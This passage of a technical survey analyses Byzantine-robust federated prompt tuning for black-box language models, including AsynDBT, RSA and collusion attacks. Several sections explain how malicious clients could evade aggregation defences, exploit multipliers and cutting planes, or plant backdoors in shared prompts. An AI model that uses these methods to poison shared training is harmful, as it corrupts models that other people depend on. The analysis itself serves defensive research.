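$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average loss over honest clients. $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows and is unrelated to the number of malicious clients. In the two-client case, $G=0$ and $B^2=1$.

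Under this condition with $G>0$, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

This threshold is the breakdown point. It is one half when $B=0$, a third when $B^2=1$ and a quarter when $B^2=2$. Below it, the excess loss in the worst case is still at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the average honest loss.

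The proof divides the clients into three groups. The first $f$ clients strongly prefer one solution, the last $f$ strongly prefer another, and the $n-2f$ in between are nearly indifferent but slightly favour the second. Either the first or the last group could be malicious. If the last group is malicious, the best honest solution lies close to the first group's preference, because the middle clients' preference is so weak. Having an honest majority therefore helps the server little. As the middle clients become more indifferent, the two preferred solutions can move further apart without violating the condition, and above the threshold the distance between them can grow without limit.

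A test on handwritten digits broadly agrees with the theorem. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients sent reversed gradients. Allouah and colleagues combined nearest-neighbour mixing with each of Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which here means at least four attackers. The older theory had put the threshold at one half. The test used one simple model and one attack, so a quarter is not a general safety margin.

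There is still a wide gap between the impossibility result and the positive result, which requires $\kappa B^2<1$. With two malicious clients out of ten, the trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$ of 2.67 satisfies this only if $B^2$ is below 0.375, while the impossibility result starts at $B^2=3$. For data in between, the theorems neither guarantee success nor rule it out.

### Guessing the number of attackers

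The trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all need a value for $f$, which is unknown in practice. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out how much harm a wrong guess $\hat{f}$ does.

If the server underestimates the number of attackers, the error can be arbitrarily large. In the ten-client example, a server that expects one attacker removes one value from each end. When the two attackers each send 1000, one of those values remains and the trimmed mean is 125.7.

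If the guess is high enough, the best achievable $\kappa$ is of the order

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}}$$

With ten clients and two attackers, this is 0.33 for a guess of two attackers, 0.6 for three and 1 for four. A higher guess gives a worse result because the server discards more honest messages.

Robust aggregation can introduce error even when there are no attackers. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. For the trimmed mean, $\kappa$ is then $\hat{f}/(n-\hat{f})$. If the server cuts two values from each end of the reports from the example's eight honest clients, it removes both reports of 0.1 and returns 0.9, although the average is 0.7. The squared error is exactly a third of the variance, which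 matches the formula's value of 2/6.

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used 16 clients and either no attackers or four that sent random noise. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Guess $\hat{f}$ | Very uneven data, no attackers | Very uneven data, 4 attackers | Fairly even data, no attackers | Fairly even data, 4 attackers |
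|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

Guarding against four attackers when there were none lowered average accuracy by about two points when the clients' data were fairly even, and by 17 when the data were very uneven. If only average accuracy matters, and there will be either no attackers or these four, the server should therefore set $\hat{f}=4$ when the chance of an attack is above roughly 3% with fairly even data, or above 28% with very uneven data. Noise is a crude attack that trimming removes easily, so the defence would improve accuracy less against a cleverer one.

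Four attackers raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.6% on very uneven data when the server guessed that there were four. The server cuts extreme values whether or not there are attackers, so it probably cut the attackers' values in place of honest ones.

### When the plain average does better

When every report must be a valid probability, the mean's largest error in the ten-client example is 0.14, compared with 0.2 for the robust rules. The mean has this advantage only because the honest clients disagree. If all eight honest clients reported 0.7, the robust rules would return 0.7, while the mean could still be off by 0.14.

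Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied training in which malicious clients follow the protocol but have false labels on their data, like email users who mark spam as legitimate to spoil a shared filter. They proved that when the honest clients' data differ enough, averaging the clients' gradients gives an error of the best possible order, whatever the share of malicious clients. The guarantees for the leading robust rules are worse in this case. The proof assumes that false labels can move a client's gradient only a limited distance from the average honest gradient.

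An attack by Karimireddy and colleagues is consistent with this, although its malicious clients do not follow the protocol. Five of 25 clients copied the messages of one honest client, so none of their messages was unusual. With digits split unevenly among the clients, the mean reached 92.7% accuracy, the geometric median 78.9%, the coordinate-wise median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%.

A server that tunes word probabilities should not conclude that the mean is safe, however. A limit on each message is not a limit on the final result. Clients start each round from the shared value $p$ and usually move only part of the way towards the value their own data favour. Suppose the honest clients move a tenth of the way and the malicious pair always reports 1. The next shared value under the mean is

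$$0.8\,(0.9p+0.07)+0.2$$

which settles at 0.91. If the pair always reports 0, it settles at 0.2. The largest error of the mean is now 0.5, while the trimmed mean and the median are still off by no more than 0.2.

If the pair instead followed the protocol on false data and moved a tenth of the way towards 1, the mean would settle at 0.76 as before. Peng and colleagues analyse this situation, and their theorem supports using the mean when clients have corrupted data. If clients wrote their own messages, the server would also have to keep each client's change per round close in size to an honest client's. Checking that the probabilities are valid does not ensure this.

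### Local training and the geometric median

Most of the proofs above assume that clients send one gradient per round, but in FedAvg they tune for several steps first. Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*, analysed this case for an algorithm called RAGA. Each honest client takes any number of local steps and sends the average of the gradients it computed along the way. The server then finds the geometric median, weighting each client by its amount of data:

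$$z=\arg\min_y\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}\,\|y-z_i\|$$

$S_i$ is the number of examples at client $i$, and $z_i$ is the client's message. The server updates the shared model by taking a step in the direction opposite to $z$.

Earlier work on the geometric median with local steps and differing data covered only strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and required a minimum number of local steps. Zuo and colleagues removed both restrictions. For general losses, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks almost as fast as $1/T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. For strongly convex losses, it falls by a constant factor each round. In both cases, some error remains and disappears only as the clients' data become alike, as the lower limit of Karimireddy and colleagues suggests. The proof assumes that honest clients' gradients never exceed a fixed size.

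RAGA tolerates malicious clients as long as they hold less than half of the data, but as in FedAvg, they can overstate how much they have. Suppose ten clients have 100 examples each, but two of them are malicious and claim to have 500 each. Those two then have 56% of the total weight. If they send the same message, the weighted geometric median is that message, whatever the other eight send. Equal weights or a cap on weights would limit this, but would also change the average that the algorithm is meant to find.

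Some approaches other than aggregation rules also have convergence proofs. AsynDBT, for example, relies on a penalty that uses only the sign of a client's disagreement.

### Where prompt systems may break the assumptions

The experiments in these papers use regression problems, handwritten digits and small images. For prompt tuning, $G$ and $B$ would have to be measured separately, and several features of prompts make the theorems harder to apply.

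An aggregate that is numerically close to the honest clients' average may still produce different behaviour. An error of 0.1 in a word's probability may change nothing, or it may change which of two words is more likely. Soft prompts also have the opposite problem, because two quite different sets of vectors may have nearly the same effect on the model. Honest clients' prompts can then be far apart, which increases the variance, even when the clients agree about the task. When clients send text, there is no honest average, so guarantees about distance from it do not apply.

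Rules that treat each number separately can return something that is not a valid list of probabilities. If three clients are each certain of a different word, their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The server can replace this with the nearest valid list, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This never moves the result further from the honest average, because that average is itself valid, so the guarantee still holds. Dividing by the total can move the result further away, and is impossible here because the total is zero.

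Theorems for noisy gradients assume that the noise has bounded variance, but black-box tuning can violate this assumption. The estimate that Diao and colleagues describe for prompt fragments contains the term $\nabla\log P$, which equals $1/p$ when a client draws a word with probability $p$. At a probability of 0.01, it multiplies the result by 100. Unless every word has a minimum probability, the variance is unbounded. Noise also scatters the honest clients' messages, which gives attackers more room to hide among them. Differing data have a similar effect, according to *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*.

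Most of the theorems assume that every client takes part in every round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random each round, attackers will be in the majority in about 5% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, this will almost certainly happen at least once, and no aggregation rule can protect a round in which it does. Sampling more clients per round reduces the risk.

Even if a system met all the assumptions, the theorems would not exclude a backdoor. They bound either the shared result's distance from the honest average or the honest clients' loss. Honest examples do not contain the trigger, so two prompts can have the same honest loss even if only one of them gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. A small distance from the honest average helps little unless someone has shown that planting the backdoor requires a larger change than the guarantee allows.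 If the aggregated values are word probabilities, an error of 0.2 can mean that a word chosen by the attacker appears in one of every five fragments drawn from the shared prompt. Karimireddy and colleagues consider only overall accuracy, and Chen and colleagues also do not address targeted attacks.

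## An algorithm with a convergence proof: AsynDBT

AsynDBT, the method of Ma, Dou and colleagues that supplied the running example, tunes prompts for a black-box model across several clients, some of which may be malicious. At each step, each client moves every number in the shared prompt up or down by a small fixed amount, so a report of 1000 counts no more than a report of 1. The server uses this limit in place of the aggregation rules above. The limit is sound for the term it applies to, but other terms in the algorithm use reports without it, and the convergence theorem does not cover malicious clients.

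### What each client tunes

In the experiments, the prompt fragment has 75 slots. For each slot $i$, a client keeps a list $p_i$ of probabilities for 100 candidate words. For each class, it also keeps a list $q$ of probabilities for 50 candidate examples from its own data. In the sentiment task, a client would therefore adjust 7,500 word probabilities and 100 example probabilities. To build a prompt, it draws one word per slot, plus one positive and one negative example.

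The server keeps a shared list $z_i$ for every slot and pulls the clients' word probabilities towards it. The example probabilities stay separate for each client. Each client chooses among its own private examples, so averaging two clients' choices would make no sense, and examples that suit one client's data may not suit another's.

Because the model is a black box, the client can only submit complete prompts and compute a loss from the outputs. Ma, Dou and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The service therefore has to return probabilities as well as text.

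The client wants to reduce the expected loss over all the prompts it might draw:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]=\sum_{S}\sum_{T}P(S)\,P(T)\,\mathcal{L}(T,S)$$

$S$ is a choice of examples and $T$ a complete fragment. There are $100^{75}$, or $10^{150}$, possible fragments, so the client cannot compute this sum. But only $P(T)$ depends on $p_i$, and the gradient of any probability $P$ equals $P\,\nabla\log P$. This gives

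$$\nabla_{p_i}\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]=\sum_{S}\sum_{T}P(S)\,P(T)\,\mathcal{L}(T,S)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(T,S)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i)\right]$$

The last step works because the client draws each word independently, so $\log P(T)$ is a sum with one term per slot, and only the term for the word $t_i$ in slot $i$ depends on $p_i$. The result is a score-function gradient, which the client estimates from a few random prompts, as in the formula of Diao and colleagues, who also subtract the average loss to reduce noise. A similar derivation gives the gradient for $q$.

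Suppose a slot has two candidate words, "overall" with probability 0.6 and "then" with probability 0.4, and the loss is 0.2 if "overall" is used and 0.7 if "then" is used. Drawing "overall" gives a gradient estimate of 0.2/0.6 for that word and zero for "then". Drawing "then" gives 0.7/0.4 for that word and zero for "overall". The estimates average 0.2 and 0.7, which is the true gradient. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes the probabilities to 0.58 and 0.33. The final correction adds the same amount to both so that they sum to 1, and "overall" ends at 0.625.

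### A problem on two levels

Which note works best depends on the examples that come with it, so Ma, Dou and colleagues nest one problem inside another. The inner problem takes the drawn examples as given and looks for word probabilities on which all honest clients can agree. The outer problem looks for the example probabilities that work best with the resulting notes. For one slot and $H$ honest clients, this is

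$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_H}\sum_{v=1}^{H}f_v(p_v^{\star},q_v)\quad\text{where}\quad(p^{\star},z^{\star})=\arg\min_{p,\,z}\sum_{v=1}^{H}g_v(p_v)\ \text{ subject to }\ p_v=z$$

Here $p_v$ is client $v$'s list of word probabilities for the slot. Both $f_v$ and $g_v$ are the client's expected loss, but $g_v$ treats the examples as fixed.

Solving the inner problem exactly after every change in $q$ would take far too many queries. The algorithm estimates the solution at regular intervals by repeating three updates $K$ times. Each client improves $p_v$ on its own data, the server moves $z$ towards the clients' lists, and the server adjusts a multiplier $\rho_v$ for each client:

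$$\rho_v\leftarrow\rho_v+\eta_\rho\,(p_v-z)$$

The multiplier keeps changing as long as the client's and server's solutions differ, and it pulls them together with growing force. This closely resembles the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard method for computing a shared solution across separate parties.

Let $\phi$ be the estimate, and let $x$ be one long list containing $z$ and every client's $p_v$. The outer problem may use only values of $x$ close to the estimate, which means that $h(x)=\|x-\phi\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences, is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. The server approximates this region with flat boundaries called cutting planes. When the current point $x_0$ lies outside the region, the server adds the constraint

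$$h(x_0)+\nabla h(x_0)^{\top}(x-x_0)\le\varepsilon$$

This excludes $x_0$ but keeps every point that satisfies the original condition. For example, if $x$ is a single number, the estimate is 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then a current value of 0.8 gives $0.3+(x-0.8)\le0.1$, or $x\le0.6$. Each plane $l$ has its own multiplier $\lambda_l$, which rises while the current point is on the wrong side of the plane and pushes the point back. The server deletes planes whose multipliers have become very small.

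### A fixed pull from each client

Outside the estimation steps, the server updates the shared list by

$$z\leftarrow\operatorname{proj}\left(z-\eta\left[\sum_{l}\lambda_l b_l+\psi\sum_{v=1}^{R}\operatorname{sign}(z-p_v)\right]\right)$$

The vector $b_l$ gives the direction in which plane $l$ acts on $z$, and proj is the final correction that makes the probabilities valid. The second sum is the defence, and it runs over all $R$ clients, honest or malicious. The function sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A client that reports a higher probability for some word than the one in $z$ therefore raises that word's probability in $z$ by $\eta\psi$, and a client that reports a lower one reduces it by the same amount.

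The final correction, which restores the total to 1, loosens the limit slightly. A client that reports certainty about one word raises that word's probability by $\eta\psi$ and lowers each of the other 99 by the same amount. If none has reached zero, the correction then adds 0.98$\eta\psi$ to every word, so the chosen word gains 1.98$\eta\psi$. One client can therefore have nearly twice the stated effect on a word, but it still cannot gain more by reporting larger numbers.

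Suppose the malicious pair in the ten-client example reports 0 and $z$ is at 0.7, the honest clients' average. The six clients at 0.9 pull $z$ up and the other four pull it down, so it rises until it reaches 0.9. It also settles there if the pair reports 0.9, 1 or 1000. With fixed reports, the sign term alone therefore moves $z$ to the median, which does not reflect the honest minority's values.

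### What RSA adds

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) designed the sign penalty in *RSA* for training whole models on differing data. In RSA, honest clients adjust their reports. Each keeps its own copy $x_v$ of the model and minimises its loss plus $\psi\|x_v-x_0\|_1$, where $x_0$ is the server's copy. A client that strongly prefers another value stays away from $x_0$ and exerts the full pull $\psi$. A client with a weaker preference moves its copy to $x_0$ and, in equilibrium, exerts a pull equal to its own gradient, so the pull increases with the strength of the preference up to $\psi$.

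This makes the choice of $\psi$ important. Suppose the eight honest clients in the example keep tuning, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value, 0.9 for six clients and 0.1 for two. The best shared value is still 0.7. Balancing the pulls gives these results for $x_0$:

| Penalty $\psi$ | No malicious clients | Pair always reports 0 | Pair always reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
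| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

A small $\psi$ puts the result near the median even without an attack. A large $\psi$ recovers the honest average when nobody attacks, but gives the malicious pair more influence when they do. Li and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if $\psi$ is at least as large as the largest entry of any honest client's gradient at that solution. That threshold is 0.6 here. With $B$ malicious clients, however, the remaining squared error is of order $\psi^2B^2$. These gradients tend to be larger when the clients' data differ more, so the server needs a larger $\psi$, which gives every client more influence. Li and colleagues recommend a value slightly below the threshold, but a server that cannot identify the honest clients cannot measure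 the threshold.

Their proofs also assume strongly convex losses, which prompt tuning doesn't have. If the other 74 slots and the examples stay fixed, the expected loss is the average of the losses for the 100 words, weighted by each word's probability. It is therefore linear in those probabilities and lacks the curvature that strong convexity requires.

RSA did well when Li and colleagues tested it on differing data. They gave the images of each handwritten digit to two of 20 clients, and the malicious clients copied one honest client's messages. With eight malicious clients, the honest ones held only six of the ten digits, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that, while Krum and both medians failed. In some of their other tests, Li and colleagues changed the penalty with the number of attackers. Under an attack that reversed and enlarged messages, for example,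 they used 0.07 against four malicious clients and 0.01 against eight. The penalty could not be tuned this way if the number of attackers were unknown.

AsynDBT's published formula for the client update has a reversed sign. The penalty should draw $p_v$ towards $z$, as it does in RSA, but the formula subtracts $\eta\psi\operatorname{sign}(z-p_v)$, which moves $p_v$ away from $z$. Code that followed the printed formula would drive honest clients apart. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Ma, Yang and Jiao, 2025) has the same reversal in an earlier algorithm, BAFDP, which uses the same penalty and threat model. The reversal is probably a misprint, and the rest of this section assumes the correct sign.

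### Reports that escape the limit

When the server estimates the inner solution, it uses a different formula for $z$:

$$z\leftarrow\operatorname{proj}\left(z-\eta\left[\sum_{v\ \text{honest}}\big(\mu(z-p_v)-\rho_v\big)+\psi\sum_{v=1}^{R}\operatorname{sign}(z-p_v)\right]\right)$$

The first sum includes only honest clients. Under the paper's threat model, the server does not know which clients are honest, so it cannot compute this sum. The obvious substitute is the sum over all clients.

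In that case, each report counts in proportion to its size. With $\eta\mu=0.01$, a report of 1000 for one word raises its entry by about 10, and the correction then gives that word a probability of 1 and every other word zero, so a single message would determine the slot's word. The experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Adam would prevent such a jump if the server applied it to $z$, but the largest message would still determine the direction of the step.

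Checking that reports are valid probabilities would stop the message of 1000, but a malicious client could still exploit the multipliers. Suppose one such client reports 0 for some word every time. Its multiplier falls at every step until $z$ reaches 0, pulling $z$ down harder each time. Meanwhile, the honest clients' multipliers and penalties draw them towards $z$. If the honest losses are convex, the step sizes are small and the process runs long enough, the result is exactly 0, however many honest clients there are. This is because methods of this kind are designed to find a value that every participant accepts, and the malicious client accepts only 0. How far one estimate moves towards 0 depends on $K$ and on whether the server keeps the multipliers for the next estimate.

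Xia, Yu and Li (2025) argue in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* that such consensus methods are naturally robust. They tested the primal-dual method of multipliers (PDMM), a relative of ADMM, with ten clients, two of which reversed their updates or added random noise. Under the reversed updates, PDMM's test accuracy was 56% higher than plain averaging's on handwritten digits and 37% higher on images of clothing.

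These results do not resolve the objection about a stubborn client. The attacks stopped after 600 of the 1,000 rounds, leaving 400 for recovery, and all the clients had similar data. Xia and colleagues compared PDMM only with plain averaging, and their theoretical argument holds only if attacks are limited in size or duration. The server in PDMM also takes a plain average of the clients' messages, so it would still have to limit the size of each message.

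Malicious reports can reach the cutting planes by two routes. The planes depend on the estimate $\phi$, which malicious clients can distort as described above. They also depend on the clients' current lists. Because $h$ is a sum of absolute differences, each plane amounts to

$$\sum_{v}s_v^{\top}(p_v-\phi_v)+s_z^{\top}(z-\phi_z)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\phi_v$ and $\phi_z$ are the parts of the estimate for client $v$ and for $z$, and $s_v$ and $s_z$ contain the signs of the differences when the server created the plane. The published formula again includes only honest clients. If the server includes everyone, a malicious client can send one list during the estimate and a completely different one afterwards. Two valid lists can differ by up to 2 in total, so the client can make the left side 2 larger for as long as it keeps sending the second list.

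The multiplier $\lambda_l$ rises in proportion to the violation. Even with valid probabilities, this client alone can add 0.2 per step at the multiplier step size used in the experiments (0.1), or 10 over 50 steps, before a small decay term limits the growth. The plane then pulls entries of $z$ with a force of up to 10, whereas the sign term limits a client to $\psi$. The plane also pulls the honest clients' lists, because $\lambda_l$ appears in their updates too.

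### Fast, slow and silent clients

A server that waits for every client in each round can go no faster than the slowest one. Jiao, Yang and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Distributed Bilevel Optimization*, call this the straggler problem and add that synchronous algorithms stop if a few clients fail to respond. AsynDBT lets the server continue with the clients it can reach. Those clients work from the last $z$ they received, and the server uses stored lists for the others. A client that has been out of contact for $\tau$ steps must take part in the next one, which limits how old a stored list can get.

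A malicious client can abuse the last rule by staying silent until the server has to wait for it, and then not answering. A time limit would end the wait, but the server would still have to decide whether to keep counting the client's old list.

Reporting more often does not give a malicious client more weight, because the sign term counts each client's latest list once per step. It does let an attacker adjust its list more often, while some of the honest lists are out of date. The protection also depends on the server storing each client's latest list. If the server counted only new arrivals and moved on after three, two fast malicious clients could repeatedly outvote the single honest one.

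Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, give fast clients more influence because those clients have processed more data. Their server weights each client's latest message by the number of updates the client has sent. The method therefore requires malicious clients to send less than half of all updates. Two malicious clients among ten reach one half if they each send four updates for every one from each honest client.

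In one of their image-classification tests, eight of 17 clients were malicious but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, and weighted rules were more accurate than unweighted ones. Their theory assumes that all clients draw data from the same source. If clients' data differed, the same weights would favour the kind of data the fastest honest clients hold, so counting each client once seems better for prompts.

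Another option is to wait for enough clients. In *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox and Chen, 2024), the server changes its model only after receiving a minimum number of updates based on the latest version, and uses late updates afterwards. Under attack, this gave up to 1.75 times the accuracy of earlier asynchronous methods. If two clients are malicious and each client sends one update, waiting for five updates guarantees an honest majority. But the server has to guess the number of malicious clients to choose the minimum, and if it waits for too many updates, stragglers will delay it again.

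Dahan and Levy also describe two methods, Zeno++ and AFLGuard, that rely on a trusted dataset at the server. A server for prompt tuning could similarly test each client's word probabilities on a few labelled sentences. This would require extra queries, and honest clients with unusual data might fail if the trusted sentences did not resemble theirs.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Ma, Dou and colleagues prove two results. First, adding cutting planes never lowers the optimal value of the approximate problem. That value cannot exceed the optimum of the problem being approximated, so it converges, though not necessarily to that optimum. The proof requires each new feasible region to lie inside the previous one. But the algorithm also deletes planes, which can enlarge the region, and updates the estimate $\phi$, which can move it, so the proof does not fully match the algorithm as it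 runs.

The main theorem bounds the number of steps AsynDBT needs to reach an $\varepsilon$-stationary point, where the squared gradient of the combined objective and constraints is at most $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a target accuracy, separate from the tolerance for the planes. At such a point, no small change would improve the solution much, but a much better solution may exist elsewhere. The bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes up to four times as many steps. The bound falls when the server reaches more clients per step and rises with the total number of clients. The paper describes this growth as exponential, but the total number of clients appears in the formula only as a square.

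Neither this limit nor its assumptions include the number of malicious clients. The theorem is about a function that sums the honest clients' losses without the sign penalty. Including the penalty would violate the assumption that gradients change smoothly, because the sign jumps from −1 to 1. Where this function's gradient is zero, $B$ malicious clients can still move each entry of $z$ by $\eta\psi B$ per step, before the final correction. The theorem doesn't show that the honest clients would cancel this movement, or how far $z$ would drift.

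Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error that remains when some clients are malicious and honest clients' data differ. AsynDBT's theorem allows any positive $\varepsilon$, and its assumptions do not exclude such data. The theorem can therefore hold only for training without malicious clients, or for a quantity other than the honest clients' loss. RSA's error bound, by contrast, contains $B^2$, the kind of term a guarantee against attackers needs.

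### The experiments

None of the AsynDBT experiments includes a malicious client. The closest evidence comes from BAFDP, which predicts mobile phone traffic. On data from Milan, its typical error for predictions one hour ahead was 55.7 without malicious clients, 55.5 when 10% of clients were malicious and 59.1 when 30% were. For predictions one day ahead, the error rose from 88.0 without malicious clients to 96.0 with 10% and 105.2 with 30%. With 10% malicious clients, RSA's errors were slightly larger than BAFDP's, at 56.9 for one hour ahead and 97.5 for one day ahead.

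These increases look modest, but Ma and colleagues do not describe what the malicious clients sent or show how plain averaging would have performed against them. In another test, training converged even when 80% of clients were malicious, which no rule can guarantee against a real attack. Ma and colleagues attribute the slower training in that test to fewer clients taking part, so the malicious clients may have been absent.

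The AsynDBT experiments measure how well the method tunes prompts when everyone is honest. Three clients used qwen-max, a commercial language model, on six classification tasks. One task was to decide whether two technical terms from 5G networks are related, with a passage from the technical standards as context. The other five came from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Ma, Dou and colleagues used ten training examples per class and 200 test items per task, and compared AsynDBT with a centralised version and seven other methods. These are the accuracies in per cent:

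| Task | AsynDBT | Centralised version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G terms | 85.05 | 87.21 | 78.50 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 85.07 | 84.92 | 86.70 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.98 | 94.40 | 94.30 |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 82.93 | 83.51 | 81.29 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 81.95 | 83.31 | 83.20 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 87.79 | 88.52 | 87.80 |

The 5G result is the only clear gain over other methods. With 200 test items and an accuracy near 85%, the choice of items alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than every other difference in the table between AsynDBT and the best alternative. The small gap between AsynDBT and its centralised version suggests that distributing the work reduces accuracy only slightly when clients are honest. Training also took nearly 40% less time than in the centralised version, but showing how much of this reduction comes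 from asynchronous updates would require a comparison with three clients that wait for each other.

Ma, Dou and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using the best result from one run of the centralised version:

| Task | Neither | Fragment only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G terms | 58 | 60 | 84 | 89 |
| CoLA | 83 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 93 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
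| MRPC | 77 | 77 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| QQP | 81 | 79 | 82 | 83.5 |
| QNLI | 84 | 84 | 88 | 89.5 |

Averaged over the six tasks, choosing examples alone added 6.5 points and tuning the fragment alone added 0.2. Adding the fragment to the chosen examples gave another 2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the examples, which AsynDBT does not share.

A malicious client could lower the others' accuracy by more than two points, because a harmful fragment may reduce accuracy far more than a good one raises it, and the tests include no harmful fragments. But each client chooses its own examples and can compare its accuracy with and without the shared fragment. If the fragment hurts, the client can leave the slot empty and would still keep about three quarters of the average gain in these tests. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor, however.

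## Simulated attacks: colluding clients that send arbitrary messages

AsynDBT's theorem does not cover malicious clients, so only experiments can show how much damage they could do. There seem to be no published experiments in which colluding clients send crafted messages to make a shared prompt worse for everyone, although a thorough search might find some. *FedPrompt* and *ShadowFPT* (2026) both test attacks on shared prompts, but those attacks aim to plant backdoors. The closest evidence comes from federated training of whole models and of adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model). In these tests, colluding clients sometimes ruined training with messages that looked ordinary, especially when the honest clients' data differed.

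### What collusion adds

A single extreme message is easy to spot, so malicious clients can instead agree on an ordinary-looking message and all send it. The best-known attack of this kind comes from *A Little Is Enough*, a 2019 paper by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg. For each number in the message, the malicious clients work out the honest average and the standard deviation, which measures how far honest values typically lie from that average. They then all send the same value, slightly to one side of the average.

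Suppose seven honest clients and three malicious ones are tuning a soft prompt, and raising one of its numbers would help. The honest clients propose changes of −0.22, −0.10, −0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.32. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.17. The attackers all propose −0.12, one standard deviation below the average. If the honest proposals had the same average but lay ten times closer together, the attackers' proposal would be 0.033, which is still a step in the right direction. The server would compute these changes:

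| Honest standard deviation | Attackers propose | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

When the honest clients are alike, the attackers can only slow training. When the honest clients differ widely, all three robust rules move the number in the wrong direction, while the plain average does less harm because it leaves the number almost unchanged. Krum does worst because the attackers' three identical proposals are one another's nearest neighbours.

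In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, malicious clients copy an honest client's messages. Each message still reflects real data, but more clients seem to hold such data than actually do. In the example, three copies would raise the copied client's share of the plain average from one seventh to four tenths. Copying would do little harm if the honest clients had similar data, because each of their messages would then be close to the average.

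### How much room differing data leave

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, ran the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on both kinds of data. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attackers saw the honest messages, knew the server's rule and chose the shift that moved the result furthest from the honest average. For the three older robust rules, the server first applied nearest-neighbour mixing. These are the accuracies in per cent:

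| Server's rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, attack | Very uneven data, no attack | Very uneven data, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.1 | 78.6 | 69.9 | 23.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 85.0 | 80.9 | 77.0 | 11.3 |
| Median | 85.2 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 15.9 |
| Krum | 84.9 | 79.9 | 70.1 | 18.8 |
| PRODIGY | 85.0 | 84.4 | 66.2 | 57.2 |

Random guessing would score 10%. The attack lowered the trimmed mean's score by 4 points when the clients' data were similar and by 66 points when they were very uneven. As in the worked example, the plain average scored higher than the older robust rules on uneven data, but it was still close to useless. Smaller groups of attackers also did serious damage. With 20 clients and very uneven data, the trimmed mean scored 53% against two attackers, 32% against four and 16% against six.

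Ergisi and colleagues propose PRODIGY, a defence in which the server lowers the score of any message whose nearest neighbours almost match it, because honest clients with different data rarely send nearly identical messages. The server also lowers the score of messages far from most others. It then drops the lowest-scoring messages and takes a weighted average of the rest. In the test with 20 clients, PRODIGY reached 70%, 69% and 62% against two, four and six attackers. The server needs no clean data, but it must know how many clients are malicious.

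Other attacks exploit this design. When the malicious clients reversed their own updates, PRODIGY's accuracy on the very uneven data in the ten-client test was 46.7%, compared with 64.0% for the plain average. Ergisi and colleagues did not test the mimic attack. Under their formula, if three attackers copied one honest client, all four messages would have identical neighbours and a score of zero, so the server would discard the honest client along with its copies. Colluders could also vary their messages slightly to look less alike, which Ergisi and colleagues leave to future research.

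### Attackers that never communicate

Colluding takes effort and may not be necessary. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) simulated malicious clients that run the same program but exchange no information. Each client trains honestly, then shifts its update in the opposite direction. It uses how far the shared model has moved in recent rounds to estimate how large a shift the server will accept.

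Mouri and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious and compared XFED with several colluding attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. This table gives the accuracy lost to each, in percentage points, when the clients' data were alike:

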